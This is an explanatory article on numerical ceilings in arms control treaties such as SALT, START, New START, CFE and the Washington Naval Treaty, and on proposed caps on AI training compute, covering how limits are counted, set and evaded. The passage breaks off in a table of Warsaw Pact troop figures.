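# Numerical Ceilings on Forces, Military Spending and AI Training Compute: How They Are Set, and How They Are Enforced When Part of the Quantity Is Hidden

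## What a numerical ceiling is and what it is meant to do

A numerical ceiling, or cap, is a hard upper limit that a law or an agreement places on something countable, such as soldiers, warships, nuclear warheads, dollars of military spending, or the computation used to train an AI system. Legislatures use ceilings to hold down the size and cost of their own armed forces, and states use them to limit one another's weapons. Researchers and some AI companies now propose ceilings on AI development, though no state appears to have adopted one as of late 2026.

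New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, is a typical case. According to Good Authority's explainer *Good to Know*, the treaty limited each side to 700 deployed missiles and heavy bombers, 800 launchers (including those out of service), and 1,550 warheads on the deployed weapons. One missile can carry several warheads, so a limit on missiles alone would still have let each side deploy more warheads.

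Ceilings of this kind have a century of history behind them:

- 1919: The Treaty of Versailles caps the German army at 100,000 men.
- 1922: Five naval powers sign the Washington Naval Treaty, which limits their largest warships by tonnage.
- 1972: The United States and the Soviet Union cap their long-range missile launchers in SALT I.
- 1991: The same two states sign START I, by Good Authority's account the largest arms control treaty in history, with a limit of 6,000 "accountable" warheads and 1,600 missiles and bombers each.
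- 2024: The European Union adopts its AI Act, in which a compute threshold triggers extra duties but forbids nothing.
- 2026: New START expires on 5 February with no replacement.

### The terms

One imaginary treaty will do for all the examples. Two states, North and South, agree to keep no more than 500 long-range missiles each.

- The ceiling is the upper limit itself: North may keep 500 missiles and may not keep 501.
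- A floor is a legal minimum for the same kind of quantity: South's parliament, afraid of looking weak, forbids its air force to go below 400.
- The unit of account is the thing the ceiling counts: here it is missiles, so warheads and money do not matter.
- A counting rule settles which items count, when, and for how much: a missile counts from the day it leaves the factory until inspectors watch a crew cut it up.
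- The baseline is the quantity on record for each side when the ceiling begins: North starts with 620 and has to scrap 120.
- Declared stock is what a holder reports and opens to checks: South lists 480 missiles and the bases where they stand.
- Hidden stock is what a holder does not report, whether by intent or through poor records: South has another 40 in a disused mine.
- Substitution means moving effort from the capped thing to an uncapped thing that does similar work: North spends the money it saves on long-range bombers.
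- Breakout is a rapid rise above the ceiling after a party leaves or breaks the agreement: South withdraws, and its factories turn out 300 missiles in a year.

### Who limits whom

When a legislature limits its own executive, the executive holds the personnel files and the accounts. To check compliance with a cap on end strength, the number of people in a military service on the last day of the fiscal year, the legislature therefore depends on reports from the departments it is limiting. It can also summon officials, send in auditors and cut the next year's budget, but cutting the budget weakens an army the legislature relies on.

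States have good reason to keep some information about their forces private, because the data that prove compliance can also help an enemy choose targets. Larsen (2009), in *An Introduction to Arms Control and Cooperative Security*, calls arms control "counterintuitive" because a state makes its security depend partly on the cooperation of a likely adversary and opens sensitive sites to foreign inspection. No higher authority can punish a state that cheats, so the injured party has to do it, usually by rearming or leaving the agreement. The prospect of that response can be enough to keep both sides restrained. Schelling (2005), in *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization*, first published in 1960, pointed to the pause in nuclear testing at the time. The two superpowers had no formal agreement and no right to inspect each other, yet both had probably stopped testing, except perhaps for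 the tests easiest to disguise. Each expected the other to resume if it did.

A government that limits firms has far more power to punish, since it can fine, prosecute or refuse a licence, but it lacks information. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a 2026 study, finds that the European Union, Britain and the United States all relied on compute figures from developers and had no independent technical means of checking them. (President Trump revoked the US executive order on AI in January 2025.) A treaty on AI compute would add this problem to the previous one, because governments would be making promises to each other about chips and records that mostly belong to companies.

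Firms can also limit themselves. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that on 30 November 2026 Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks and promised to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build better ones. These limits are numerical, but a company can lift limits it has set for itself.

### Three aims, and a case where they conflict

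The standard account of the purpose of arms limits comes from *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), by the economist Thomas Schelling and the political scientist Morton Halperin. Arms Control Wonk's *Heroes of Arms Control* (2019) calls it the most important book on the subject. Schelling and Halperin wanted arms control to reduce the likelihood of a war that neither side wants, the destruction if war comes, and the cost of preparing for it. They did not propose disarmament as the final goal, and they held that arms control should serve substantially the same ends as military strategy. The number of weapons a treaty removes is therefore a poor measure of its success. In practice, Larsen writes, the first aim came to overshadow the other two.

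A lower ceiling may not serve all three aims. Fewer missiles cost less and do less damage, but they do not necessarily make war less likely. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980) worked through a case where they make it more likely.

Suppose a country needs 100 of its missiles to survive a surprise attack, because retaliating with fewer would not deter the attacker. Each attacking missile has an even chance of destroying its target, and the attacker fires everything at once, without seeing which shots have hit. On average, one shot at every target leaves half of them intact, two shots leave a quarter, and three leave an eighth.

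| Ceiling for each side | Shots per target that leave 100 standing | Missiles the attacker must fire | Missiles needed above the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 200 | 0 |
| 400 | 2 | 800 | 400 |
| 800 | 3 | 2,400 | 1,600 |

The last column is calculated by subtraction. To push the survivors below 100, the attacker needs slightly more than each figure. In general, with a ceiling of N, the attack takes N × log₂(N/100) missiles, which grows faster than N.

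At a ceiling of 200, then, a state in full compliance is only a handful of missiles short of being able to disarm its rival, and it could make up the difference by hiding a few. At 800 it would have to hide or rapidly build 1,600, which is much harder. The higher ceiling gives both sides less reason to strike first and makes cheating less rewarding. It also means paying for four times as many missiles, and if war comes anyway, there are four times as many to fire. So the first aim favors a higher ceiling, while the other two favor a lower one.

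Schelling thought the example too simplified to make a case for arms races. Jervis, in *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War*, sets out a deeper objection, that the calculation assumes wars start because each side fears the other will strike first. Some may start that way, and 1914 is the usual example. Others start because nobody deterred an aggressor, as in 1939. Anyone who worries mainly about the second kind may not want the rival's missiles to be safe, since a threat to defend allies is more believable from a state that could limit the retaliation. Jervis replies that even a small clash between nuclear powers can escape control, so the threat remains somewhat believable when both arsenals are secure. Either way, the right ceiling depends on a theory of what causes wars.

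### Why a number appeals

A number is simple and public. A legislator or journalist can compare a limit of 1,550 warheads with a reported total without knowing how a warhead works. A number is also hard to argue with once it is in place, and Schelling explains why. In most bargaining, there is a range of outcomes that both parties would accept rather than have no deal, so each could concede a little more. Round numbers, equal shares and old precedents give them a place to stop, because each party can see that the other sees it too. A negotiator who has come down from 60 per cent can hold at 50 more easily than at 49, because going past 50 suggests that he will keep conceding. When governments had to share the costs of UNRRA, a United Nations relief agency, they considered many formulas and settled on a flat 1 per cent of gross national product.

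That was also the formula the United States preferred. An obvious number can still favour one party or be poorly chosen.

Some all-or-nothing limits are easier to maintain than any numerical ceiling. Schelling argued that rivals who limit themselves without a written agreement do best with all-or-nothing distinctions, and that a limit on any use of nuclear weapons was far more likely to hold than a limit on the number used. A ceiling of 1,550 warheads is a less obvious stopping point than zero, since it could have been 1,600, so it depends more on written rules and on checking.

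### Three ways a ceiling fails

The drafters may count the wrong thing. Schelling observed that 200 bombers safe from attack may be worth as much as 2,000 with a one-in-ten chance of surviving. A cap on bombers would treat the second force as ten times the size of the first. The missile table above has the same weakness. If each missile carries three warheads that can hit separate targets, 800 missiles deliver 2,400 shots, the number in the bottom row. The higher ceiling then no longer provides safety, even though nobody has exceeded it.

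A party may lose track of part of the quantity or hide it, as Italy did when it understated the weight of its warships under the Washington Naval Treaty. An inspector needs to know whether anyone can hide enough to matter. That depends on the level of the ceiling, because a small secret stock counts for more when everyone else has little. It also depends on how much a cheat needs. *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, a Mint article by researchers, concedes that a single computer training a small model may be undetectable. It argues that training something well beyond today's leading models would tie up hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years.

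A state may also shift its effort to weapons that the ceiling doesn't cover. New START limited long-range nuclear forces but, as Good Authority notes, left out Russia's shorter-range tactical weapons and newer hypersonic, undersea and space systems. A state could build any of these and stay within the treaty's limits.

The remedies differ, and they interfere with each other. A bad unit needs a better definition, a hidden stock needs inspectors and intelligence, and substitution needs a ceiling that covers more. But broader coverage means more to inspect and more room to dispute what counts.

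### Training compute, FLOP and H100-equivalents

An AI model like those behind chatbots is a very long list of numbers. In the main stage of training, a computer runs a piece of text through the model, compares the model's prediction of what comes next with what actually comes next, and adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this across trillions of fragments of text. Nearly all of the work is multiplying and adding numbers that can have a fractional part. Each such multiplication or addition is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and training compute is the total number of FLOPs used to train a model.

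A common rule of thumb estimates training compute by multiplying the number of parameters in a model by the number of tokens (fragments of text) it is trained on, then multiplying by six. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens would take about 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³, or 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

FLOP/s, or FLOP per second, measures speed. The H100, an AI chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022, runs at roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP/s at the precision usual in training. If a training run achieves 40 per cent of that speed, one H100 would take about 800 years to reach 10²⁵ FLOP, and 10,000 would take about a month. Because data centres mix many kinds of chip, analysts often convert them all into H100-equivalents, counting a chip with half the speed as half an H100. Like other counting rules, this one is open to dispute, because a chip that does arithmetic quickly may move data slowly.

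A ceiling in FLOP limits the computation a developer performs, while a ceiling in H100-equivalents limits the equipment it has. Equipment is easier to find, but the same chips can serve customers or train a new model, so counting them does not show how they are being used.

*How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of proposed international agreements, separates strict thresholds, which nobody may cross, from regulated ones, above which a developer needs a licence or a monitor. Only strict thresholds are ceilings, and those in the survey's table for training compute range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains both kinds of threshold. It would monitor training runs above 10²² FLOP and prohibit further training of existing models above 10²³ FLOP.

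All three failures could plausibly happen with compute. Developers may misreport how much they use. They may get around a limit by fine-tuning an existing model, by training a small model on a larger one's answers (distillation), or by splitting a run so that no single report covers all of it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* lists all of these methods. FLOP may also be the wrong thing to count, or become so. The same study estimates that compute for leading models doubles about every six months, so a fixed cap restricts companies more each year relative to what they would otherwise do. Meanwhile, better methods get more ability out of each operation, so the same cap limits ability less and less.

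Some recent proposals therefore use other units. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), OpenAI wants common benchmarks based partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that companies move much of their compute out of research on making models more capable, which would be capped at 15 per cent, and that auditors verify how each company divides its compute.

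## Choosing the unit and writing the counting rules

Two rivals have to agree on what to count before they can argue over a number. A good unit is one that tracks the danger or cost that worries them, that an outsider can observe without taking the holder's word, and that a party can't easily replace with something the ceiling leaves out.

Hardly any unit passes all of these tests. Warheads do the damage in a nuclear war, so counting them measures the danger closely. But a warhead fits in the back of a lorry, and a nose cone covers it once it is mounted on a missile. Satellites can photograph the missile's silo, but it looks much the same whether the missile inside has one warhead or ten. Spending measures cost by definition, but a government can move it into another ministry's budget. An army that has to cut soldiers to meet a cap can hire contractors instead.

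Which test matters most depends on who is counting. A legislature that can inspect the payroll can use a unit that satellites cannot detect. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union had little besides satellites to count each other's missiles with, so they began by counting silos.

### From silos to warheads

SALT I's limits on offensive missiles were mostly a freeze. The Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* recounts that neither side could start building fixed launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles after 1 July 1972. These launchers were easy to see, but there was still room for dispute over what counted as one, because a photograph can show a new silo without showing its intended use. Heritage's list of alleged Soviet violations includes "special-purpose" silos, which may have been launch control centres rather than launchers.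 A bigger weakness was that the freeze did not limit warheads, and both sides went on to fit several to each missile.

The next treaty had to deal with those extra warheads without any way of looking inside a missile. The American Presidency Project's *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* reproduces the text of SALT II, which Jimmy Carter and Leonid Brezhnev signed in 1979 and the US Senate never approved. It still counted launchers and bombers, but it put limits inside limits:

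- 2,400 missile launchers and heavy bombers for each side, falling to 2,250 in 1981
- within that total, 1,320 launchers of multi-warhead missiles and bombers with long-range cruise missiles
- within the 1,320, no more than 1,200 launchers of multi-warhead missiles
- within the 1,200, no more than 820 on land

The negotiators used flight tests, which each side could watch from a distance, to decide which missiles fell under the inner limits. Once a state had tested a type of missile with two or more independently aimed warheads, every launcher of that type counted as a multi-warhead launcher. The Soviet RS-18 had flown both with one warhead and with several, so all its launchers counted, whatever each missile carried. The two sides also agreed to count all land-based launchers around Derazhnya and Pervomaysk, two Soviet missile areas, as multi-warhead launchers.

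This rule deliberately overcounts. A state that puts a single warhead on a multi-warhead missile gets no credit for doing so, but its rival doesn't have to guess how many warheads the missile carries. SALT II also barred both sides from testing an existing land-based missile with more warheads than that missile had already carried, because otherwise the number on each launcher could have kept rising.

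Bombers were harder to count because one airframe can do several jobs. The Soviet Union used 31 Myasishchev aircraft as tankers, but the same type also served as a heavy bomber. It promised to alter the tankers so that satellite images would show they couldn't perform a bomber's mission. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the negotiators also argued for years over whether another Soviet aircraft, the Backfire, should count toward the 2,400 limit. The treaty's list of existing heavy bombers does not include it.

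In 1991, START I moved the main ceiling to warheads, but it still did not count them one by one. The U.S. Department of State's *START Treaty*, the text of that agreement, uses a shared database that assigns a fixed number of warheads to each existing type of missile. Multiplying that number by the number of missiles deployed gives the total for that type. The treaty limited each side to 6,000 warheads overall, with no more than 4,900 on missiles and no more than 1,540 of those on the heaviest land-based missiles.

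If a treaty counts a fixed number of warheads for each missile type, a state has an incentive to test a new missile with one warhead and add more later. START therefore set a minimum count for new single-warhead missiles by taking 40 per cent of the weight the missile can throw, dividing it by the weight of the lightest warhead it has flown with, and rounding down. For a new missile that can throw 2,100 kilograms and has a 200-kilogram warhead, this gives 840 ÷ 200, or 4.2, so the missile counts as having at least four warheads even if it has only flown with one. If a missile went through the motions of releasing a warhead during a test without letting one go, that also added one to the number of warheads tested.

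A state could ask to have fewer warheads counted on some existing types, up to a total reduction of 1,250 warheads. For the larger cuts, it had to destroy the platform that held the warheads and fit a new one, because warheads could be put back in the empty spaces on the old platform.

New START finally counted the warheads on each deployed missile. According to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*, this was possible because the two sides exchanged lists of what each missile carried and let inspectors check a sample. The launcher limit included empty launchers, so that neither side could keep a large reserve to arm quickly and exceed the treaty's limits. The treaty did not limit spare missiles, but each side had to report where they were.

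Bombers remained an exception, each counting as one warhead although it could carry 16 to 20 weapons. Both countries normally keep bomber weapons in storage, so inspectors would find none aboard to count, and the negotiators settled on an arbitrary figure.

### One force under three rules

To see how much difference these rules make, suppose North, from the imaginary treaty above, has 600 deployed missiles and 100 bombers. It has tested some of its missiles with more warheads than they now carry, and the START database lists each missile type at the number of warheads tested. North follows the American version of the START bomber rule, which counts ten warheads for each of the first 150 bombers with long-range nuclear cruise missiles and one for each bomber without them.

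| North's force | SALT II count | START count | New START count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 land-based missiles, tested with 3 warheads, carrying 1 | 300 | 900 | 300 |
| 100 land-based missiles, tested with 1, carrying 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 200 submarine missiles, tested with 8, carrying 4 | 200 | 1,600 | 800 |
| 60 bombers with long-range cruise missiles | 60 | 600 | 60 |
| 40 bombers with bombs only | 40 | 40 | 40 |
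| Total | 700 launchers and bombers | 3,240 warheads | 1,300 warheads |

Under SALT II, 560 of the 700 also count toward the sublimit of 1,320, including the 300 land-based missiles that now carry one warhead each. Under START, the warhead total depends partly on which country owns the force. Each cruise-missile bomber counted as ten warheads if it was American and eight if it was Soviet, so the same force would total 3,120 if it were Soviet.

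North has 1,200 warheads on its missiles today and none on its bombers. If it loaded every missile with as many warheads as that type has been tested with, and put 16 weapons on every bomber, it could deliver 4,200. The New START total of 1,300 is therefore a fair guide to what North could launch now, and a government that fears a surprise attack should care more about that figure. The START total of 3,240 is a better guide to what North could launch after some months of loading, so it should matter more to a government that fears breakout.

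The New START rule also rewards replacing missiles with bombers. If North scraps 24 submarine missiles with four warheads each and buys six bombers that can carry 16 weapons each, it can still deliver 96 weapons, but its official count drops by 90.

New Paradigms Forum's *The "New START" Agreement* used this rule to attack the claim that the treaty cut arsenals by a third. The previous treaty had set a range with an upper end of 2,200 warheads, and a state already near the lower end would have had to remove only about 150. Because the new treaty counted each bomber as one warhead, the paper argued, it might not force any reduction in deployed warheads. This is a sound objection to the claimed one-third cut. It is a weaker objection to the treaty itself, because undercounting bombers is safer than undercounting missiles. Bombers take hours to reach their targets and are poor weapons for a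 surprise attack.

### Tanks from the Atlantic to the Urals

When NATO and the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, negotiated the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE), they had far more things to count, and all of them could move. The 22 states that signed the treaty on 19 November 1990 chose to limit five kinds of equipment that an army needs for a large offensive, and gave each bloc the same limits.

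| Equipment | Limit for each bloc | Of which in active units |
|---|---|---|
| Battle tanks | 20,000 | 16,500 |
| Armoured combat vehicles | 30,000 | 27,300 |
| Artillery pieces | 20,000 | 17,000 |
| Combat aircraft | 6,800 | no separate limit |
| Attack helicopters | 2,000 | no separate limit |

Ground equipment outside active units had to go into designated storage sites. Of the 30,000 armoured vehicles allowed to each bloc, no more than 18,000 could be infantry fighting vehicles or vehicles with heavy guns, so a bloc that wanted all 30,000 had to fill the rest with troop carriers, which are less useful in an attack.

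The treaty covered Europe from the Atlantic to the Ural Mountains and set lower ceilings for smaller zones within that area, to prevent a bloc from massing its whole allowance near the centre. The Federation of American Scientists' *Article III*, a copy of the US government's analysis of the treaty, explains that the inner zones had no limits on aircraft and helicopters because these move too easily for such limits to be practical.

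Inside the area, everything in the five categories counted unless it fell under one of seven exceptions, such as being in a museum, awaiting export or passing through for no more than a week. If a state that had always kept about 50 tanks for research suddenly declared 500 under that exception, the other states could demand an explanation.

The Soviet Union used the boundary at the Urals to keep equipment out of the treaty's count. The *Statement of the Representative of the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1991) says that it moved 16,400 tanks, 15,900 armoured vehicles and 25,000 artillery pieces east of the mountains between January 1989 and the day of signature. Roughly half of the tanks went to units in the eastern Soviet Union and half went into storage. The Heritage Foundation's *Moscow's Actions Jeopardize Conventional Arms Control* said NATO had expected the treaty to make the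 Soviets destroy about 80,000 pieces of equipment, and that they would now destroy less than half that number.

None of this broke the treaty, which did not apply before signature or beyond the Urals. The move took tens of thousands of weapons away from the front, which was much of what NATO wanted, but trains could bring them back. In June 1991 Moscow promised to destroy or convert at least 14,500 of them by the end of 1995 and not to store the rest in ready-made sets for military formations. The promise was political and had no legal force. Russia was still agreeing to honour it in 1996, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Russia Reaches Agreement on CFE*.

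Another Soviet move came closer to wrecking the treaty. The army reassigned three motorised rifle divisions to the naval infantry and coastal defence forces, and Moscow then left their equipment out of its count, along with armoured vehicles that belonged to the Strategic Rocket Forces, which ran its land-based nuclear missiles. The *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Statements*, another US government document, puts the disputed total at almost 5,500 items.

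The Soviets argued that equipment assigned to naval units was exempt because the treaty left out naval forces, and Defence Minister Dmitriy Yazov said it might belong in a future naval agreement. But the counting rule applied to all tanks in the area, including those assigned to naval units. All 21 other signatories, including Moscow's allies, rejected the Soviet reading. If they had accepted it, any state could have evaded the ceiling by transferring a division to its navy on paper, without moving any tanks.

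The Federation of American Scientists' *Over my dead body!* takes its title from what the American negotiator, James Woolsey, told Yazov when they met in Moscow in December 1990. The US government refused to send the treaty to the Senate. In March 1991 the Soviets offered to count half of the disputed weapons, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Offer U.S. 'Half a Loaf' on European Arms Treaty*. American officials took the offer as a sign that the Soviets wanted a way out of the dispute. General Mikhail Moiseyev brought better terms to Washington in May.

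The final deal, announced in Vienna on 14 June, let both governments keep their reading of the rule. The Soviet Union capped the naval infantry and coastal defence equipment at existing levels, and agreed to keep the rest of its forces far enough below the ceilings to make room for it. That meant removing another 933 tanks, 1,725 armoured vehicles and 1,080 artillery pieces from the area. The rocket forces could keep 1,701 troop carriers outside the total. American experts accepted this partly because they worried about the security of nuclear materials if the Soviet Union became less stable. The Soviet Union agreed to follow the broad counting rule for everything else in future.

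Whether the treaty limited the equipment was in dispute, so the drafters wrote of equipment "in the Treaty-limited categories", a phrase that left the question open. The Soviets were to destroy or convert 50 per cent of the 933 tanks inside the treaty area, which is 466.5. When the American lawyers pointed this out, the Soviet negotiators agreed to round up.

By the end of 1995, the parties had destroyed or converted more than 52,000 pieces of equipment, but the treaty's basic unit had already begun to fail because it set limits for two blocs, one of which had dissolved in 1991. The Soviet Union's successor states had to divide its allowance, and Russia, which was fighting in Chechnya, said it couldn't meet the limits for the northern Caucasus. In 1996 the parties relaxed those limits. In 1999 they signed an adapted treaty with a ceiling for each country, but the NATO states refused to ratify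 it until Russia honoured its commitments to withdraw troops from Georgia and Moldova.

Meanwhile, the former Warsaw Pact members were joining NATO, though the original treaty still placed them in the eastern group. Russia suspended its participation in 2007 and withdrew on 7 November 2023. NATO's members responded by suspending theirs. The treaty was harder to keep because its limits assumed two fixed alliances, though better counting rules would not have settled the quarrel over NATO's expansion and Russian troops abroad.

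### What a counting rule must state

These treaties ran into many of the same gaps, and a drafter can use them as a checklist.

- Item: The rule must say which object counts, and for how much. If a state stored a missile in pieces, START counted the first stage as the whole missile, so a state could not keep uncounted missiles as kits.
- Place: A boundary needs a rule for what crosses it. The CFE Treaty gave equipment in transit seven days, but its drafters had no answer to equipment that left before signature and stayed just outside.
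- Date: One date fixes the baseline, and another fixes when a new item starts to count. With a baseline from the start of 1989, the CFE Treaty would have caught much of what went east. For a new missile silo, START began counting when builders had dug the shaft and poured the concrete, or a year after digging began if that came first. NTI's *New START Treaty* waits until they have fitted and closed the door, which is easier to agree on but gives less warning.
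- Storage: SALT II counted weapons in reserve or in mothballs in full. The CFE Treaty let each bloc keep 3,500 of its 20,000 tanks in storage only, and New START counted empty launchers but not spare missiles. Each choice sets how large a reserve a state can legally keep.
- Conversion: The rule must say what change takes an item out of its category, and how hard that change must be to undo. The Soviets could remove 753 armoured carriers from the count by taking out the seats on one side and welding in ammunition racks. A START launcher rebuilt for a new type of missile had to be unable to fire the old type.
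- Destruction: A weapon should keep counting until its owner has destroyed it by an agreed method that the other side can observe. Under START, a silo still counted as full after a crew had lifted the missile out. To take its B-52 bombers off the books, the United States cut them up with a six-tonne blade and left the pieces in the desert for three months, where Russian satellites could photograph them.

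## Setting the number and settling disputes over it

Once rivals know what they are counting, they can freeze what each side has, give everyone the same total, fix a ratio, or cut each force by the same percentage. After a war, the winner can dictate the loser's number. To see how much the choice matters, suppose North has 600 missiles and South has 400.

| Method | North's ceiling | South's ceiling | North scraps | South scraps |
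|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze | 600 | 400 | 0 | 0 |
| Equal totals of 400 | 400 | 400 | 200 | 0 |
| Ratio of 5:4, with North at 500 | 500 | 400 | 100 | 0 |
| Cut of 50 per cent | 300 | 200 | 300 | 200 |
| North wins a war and dictates terms | none | 100 | 0 | 300 |

A freeze is usually the quickest ceiling to agree on, because nobody has to destroy anything and satellites only have to detect new construction. It favours whichever side is ahead when it starts and disadvantages a side whose new weapons are half built. It also encourages both sides to build quickly during the talks.

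Equal totals are easy to defend in public, since an equal share is one of the obvious stopping points that Schelling described. The weaker side gains most, since in the example North destroys a third of its missiles and South destroys none. North may object that equal numbers don't bring equal security if it has a longer border to defend or a second enemy.

With a ratio, the stronger side gives up less and is more likely to sign. But the weaker side must publicly accept that it ranks below its rival, and there is seldom an obvious reason to choose one ratio over a slightly different one.

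A percentage cut can leave South worse off, even though it sounds fair because both sides give up the same share. Halving North's 600 missiles and South's 400 keeps the ratio at 3:2 and narrows North's lead from 200 missiles to 100. But South needs 100 missiles to deter an attack. If each shot has an even chance of destroying a missile, as in Schelling's example, North would need 800 shots before the cut to reduce South's force to that level, and it has only 600. After the cut, North needs 200 shots and has 300. If it fires them all, South is left with about 75 missiles.

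When the winner of a war dictates the ceiling, it gets the number it wants at once, without bargaining. But the loser has little reason to respect the ceiling except fear of the winner, which was the problem with the limits the Treaty of Versailles placed on Germany.

The method also affects which way a party would want to lie about its baseline. Under a freeze or a percentage cut, a larger declared stock brings a higher ceiling. If South claims 500 missiles instead of 400, halving gives it a ceiling of 250 instead of 200. When the treaty sets the totals directly, a false baseline doesn't change the ceiling, but a party that declares fewer weapons has fewer to destroy. North would then rather report 500 missiles than 600.

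### The Washington Naval Treaty

The naval powers that met in Washington in November 1921 combined a halt to building with a ratio between their fleets. Charles Evans Hughes, the US Secretary of State, opened the conference with a plan he had kept secret, under which the powers would stop building battleships and scrap many of those they had built or begun. According to the US Department of Defense's *United States Cryptologic History*, Arthur Balfour, the head of the British delegation, had to work out his country's policy as he sat waiting to reply.

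The treaty measured navies in tons, so the delegates had to agree on how to weigh a ship. A warship that has to cross the Pacific carries much more fuel than one that stays in the Mediterranean. If fuel had counted toward the limit, the long-range navies would have had to give up guns and armour to carry it. The delegates settled on "standard displacement", the weight of a ship ready for sea with its crew, ammunition, stores and drinking water, but without fuel or reserve water for the boilers. The blog Naval Gazing (2018) points out that no ship was ever in this condition, but the rule made an American ship and an Italian one of the same official tonnage more evenly matched.

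The treaty's text, in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), defines a new capital ship as a warship, other than an aircraft carrier, that displaces more than 10,000 tons or has a gun with a caliber over 8 inches. In practice this meant battleships and battlecruisers. Each country kept the existing ships listed for it, and a ceiling applied as it replaced them.

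| Country | Capital ships kept at first (tons) | Ceiling as ships are replaced (tons) | Aircraft carrier ceiling (tons) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 500,650 | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| British Empire | 580,450 | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| Japan | 301,320 | 315,000 | 81,000 |
| France | 221,170 (metric) | 175,000 | 60,000 |
| Italy | 182,800 (metric) | 175,000 | 60,000 |

The replacement ceilings for the United States, Britain and Japan were in the ratio 5:5:3. On the same scale, France and Italy were each at about 1.67, although a historical note by the NSA, the American codebreaking agency, gives 1.75. Britain started 55,450 tons above its ceiling and did not have to meet it immediately. A ship was normally due for replacement after 20 years, and with a few exceptions nobody could start a new capital ship before November 1931.

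No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry a gun of more than 16 inches. Without this rule, a navy could have put its tonnage into a few giant ships, and the others would have felt obliged to do the same. The tonnage totals allowed 15 ships of 35,000 tons each for the United States and Britain, nine for Japan, and five each for France and Italy. Carriers could be up to 27,000 tons, though each navy could build two of up to 33,000. Other warships could be up to 10,000 tons with 8-inch guns, but the treaty did not limit how many a navy could have, and the navies went on to compete in building cruisers.

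The baseline caused little trouble. The treaty listed 70 capital ships by name and used the tonnage each navy had already assigned to its own ships, so nobody had to measure the old ships again. Battleships are also hard to hide. The delegates did argue over the *Mutsu*, a new Japanese battleship that Hughes had wanted to scrap. Japan refused to give it up, so the United States kept two ships it was still building, and Britain was allowed to build two new ones. Both countries agreed to scrap older ships when the new ones were ready.

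Japan's share was harder to settle. Its delegates asked for seven tons for every ten American ones, and the United States and Britain offered six. With the American ceiling at 525,000 tons, the difference was 52,500 tons, or one and a half battleships of the largest size. But Japanese and American naval officers thought it might decide whether Japan could hold off the American fleet. Japanese planners assumed that an attacking fleet needed about one and a half times the defender's strength. The Americans would have 1.43 times Japan's tonnage at 10:7 and 1.67 times at 10:6.

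Hughes had access to Japan's negotiating instructions without the Japanese knowing. Herbert Yardley ran a secret codebreaking office in New York, funded by the State and War Departments. The US Department of Defense's *The Many Lives of Herbert O. Yardley* describes a telegram that Tokyo sent on 28 November to Admiral Katō Tomosaburō, the head of the Japanese delegation. In it, Tokyo told Katō to avoid a clash with Britain and America and allowed him to accept 10:6 if they pressed him. Yardley's staff had decoded and translated the telegram by 2 December. Hughes kept pressing, and Japan gave way about a week later.

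The telegram may not have changed the result. The US Department of Defense's history of naval codebreaking notes that the conference might have settled on 10:6 anyway, because the United States and Britain both wanted it and had strong positions. The New York Times had also guessed how far Japan would go. The telegram probably gave Hughes confidence that he could refuse 10:7 without wrecking the conference.

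Britain's codebreakers were better than Yardley and could read the main American and Japanese codes. But the important Japanese telegrams travelled directly between Tokyo and Washington on cables the British could not tap, and the American delegates were at home and had little need to send telegrams.

Japan lost the argument over the ratio but still benefited from the treaty. It was the weakest of the three largest naval powers and would have fallen much further behind if all three had kept building. It also scrapped far fewer ships than the other two, while the United States scrapped the most. According to The National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*, Katō saw that limits could help Japan by making the American fleet smaller.

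Japan also gained from a freeze on bases. The United States agreed not to build new bases or fortifications on most of its Pacific islands, including Guam and the Philippines but not Hawaii. Britain accepted the same rule for Hong Kong, and Japan for Formosa and several other island groups. An American fleet sailing against Japan would have had to fight far from its main bases, which made up for some of the tonnage Japan did not get. When two sides cannot agree on a number, they can sometimes bargain over something else that affects how much the number matters.

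The same powers found at Geneva in 1927 that a ratio does not settle how large the navies can be. Britain offered to extend the 5:5:3 ratio to cruisers and other ships, but at a tonnage that no American government would pay for. The Americans wanted a lower tonnage, Japan wanted 3.5 instead of 3 for the lighter ships, and the conference collapsed.

### Two counts of the Warsaw Pact's troops

NATO and the Warsaw Pact had no list of named ships to start from when they opened talks on troop limits in Vienna in October 1973. The talks covered forces in West Germany, Belgium, the Netherlands, Luxembourg, East Germany, Poland and Czechoslovakia. NATO called them the Mutual and Balanced Force Reductions (MBFR) talks. The Soviet delegates objected to "balanced" because it implied that the Pact, which had more troops in the area, should make the larger cuts.

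The argument over the name was also about the method. NATO wanted equal totals. In November 1973 it proposed that the United States first withdraw 29,000 soldiers and the Soviet Union a tank army of 68,000 men and 1,700 tanks. Each alliance would then be allowed 700,000 ground troops and 200,000 air force personnel. The Pact wanted each side to remove 20,000 troops and every country then to cut its forces by 15 per cent, which would have preserved the Pact's lead in numbers.

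In 1976 the Pact gave figures for its own forces in the area, and NATO did not believe them.

| Warsaw Pact forces in the area | Pact's figure | NATO's estimate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground | 815,000 | 956,000 | 141,000 |
| Air | 182,000 | 224,000 | 42,000 |
| Total | 997,000 | 1,180,000 | 183,000 |

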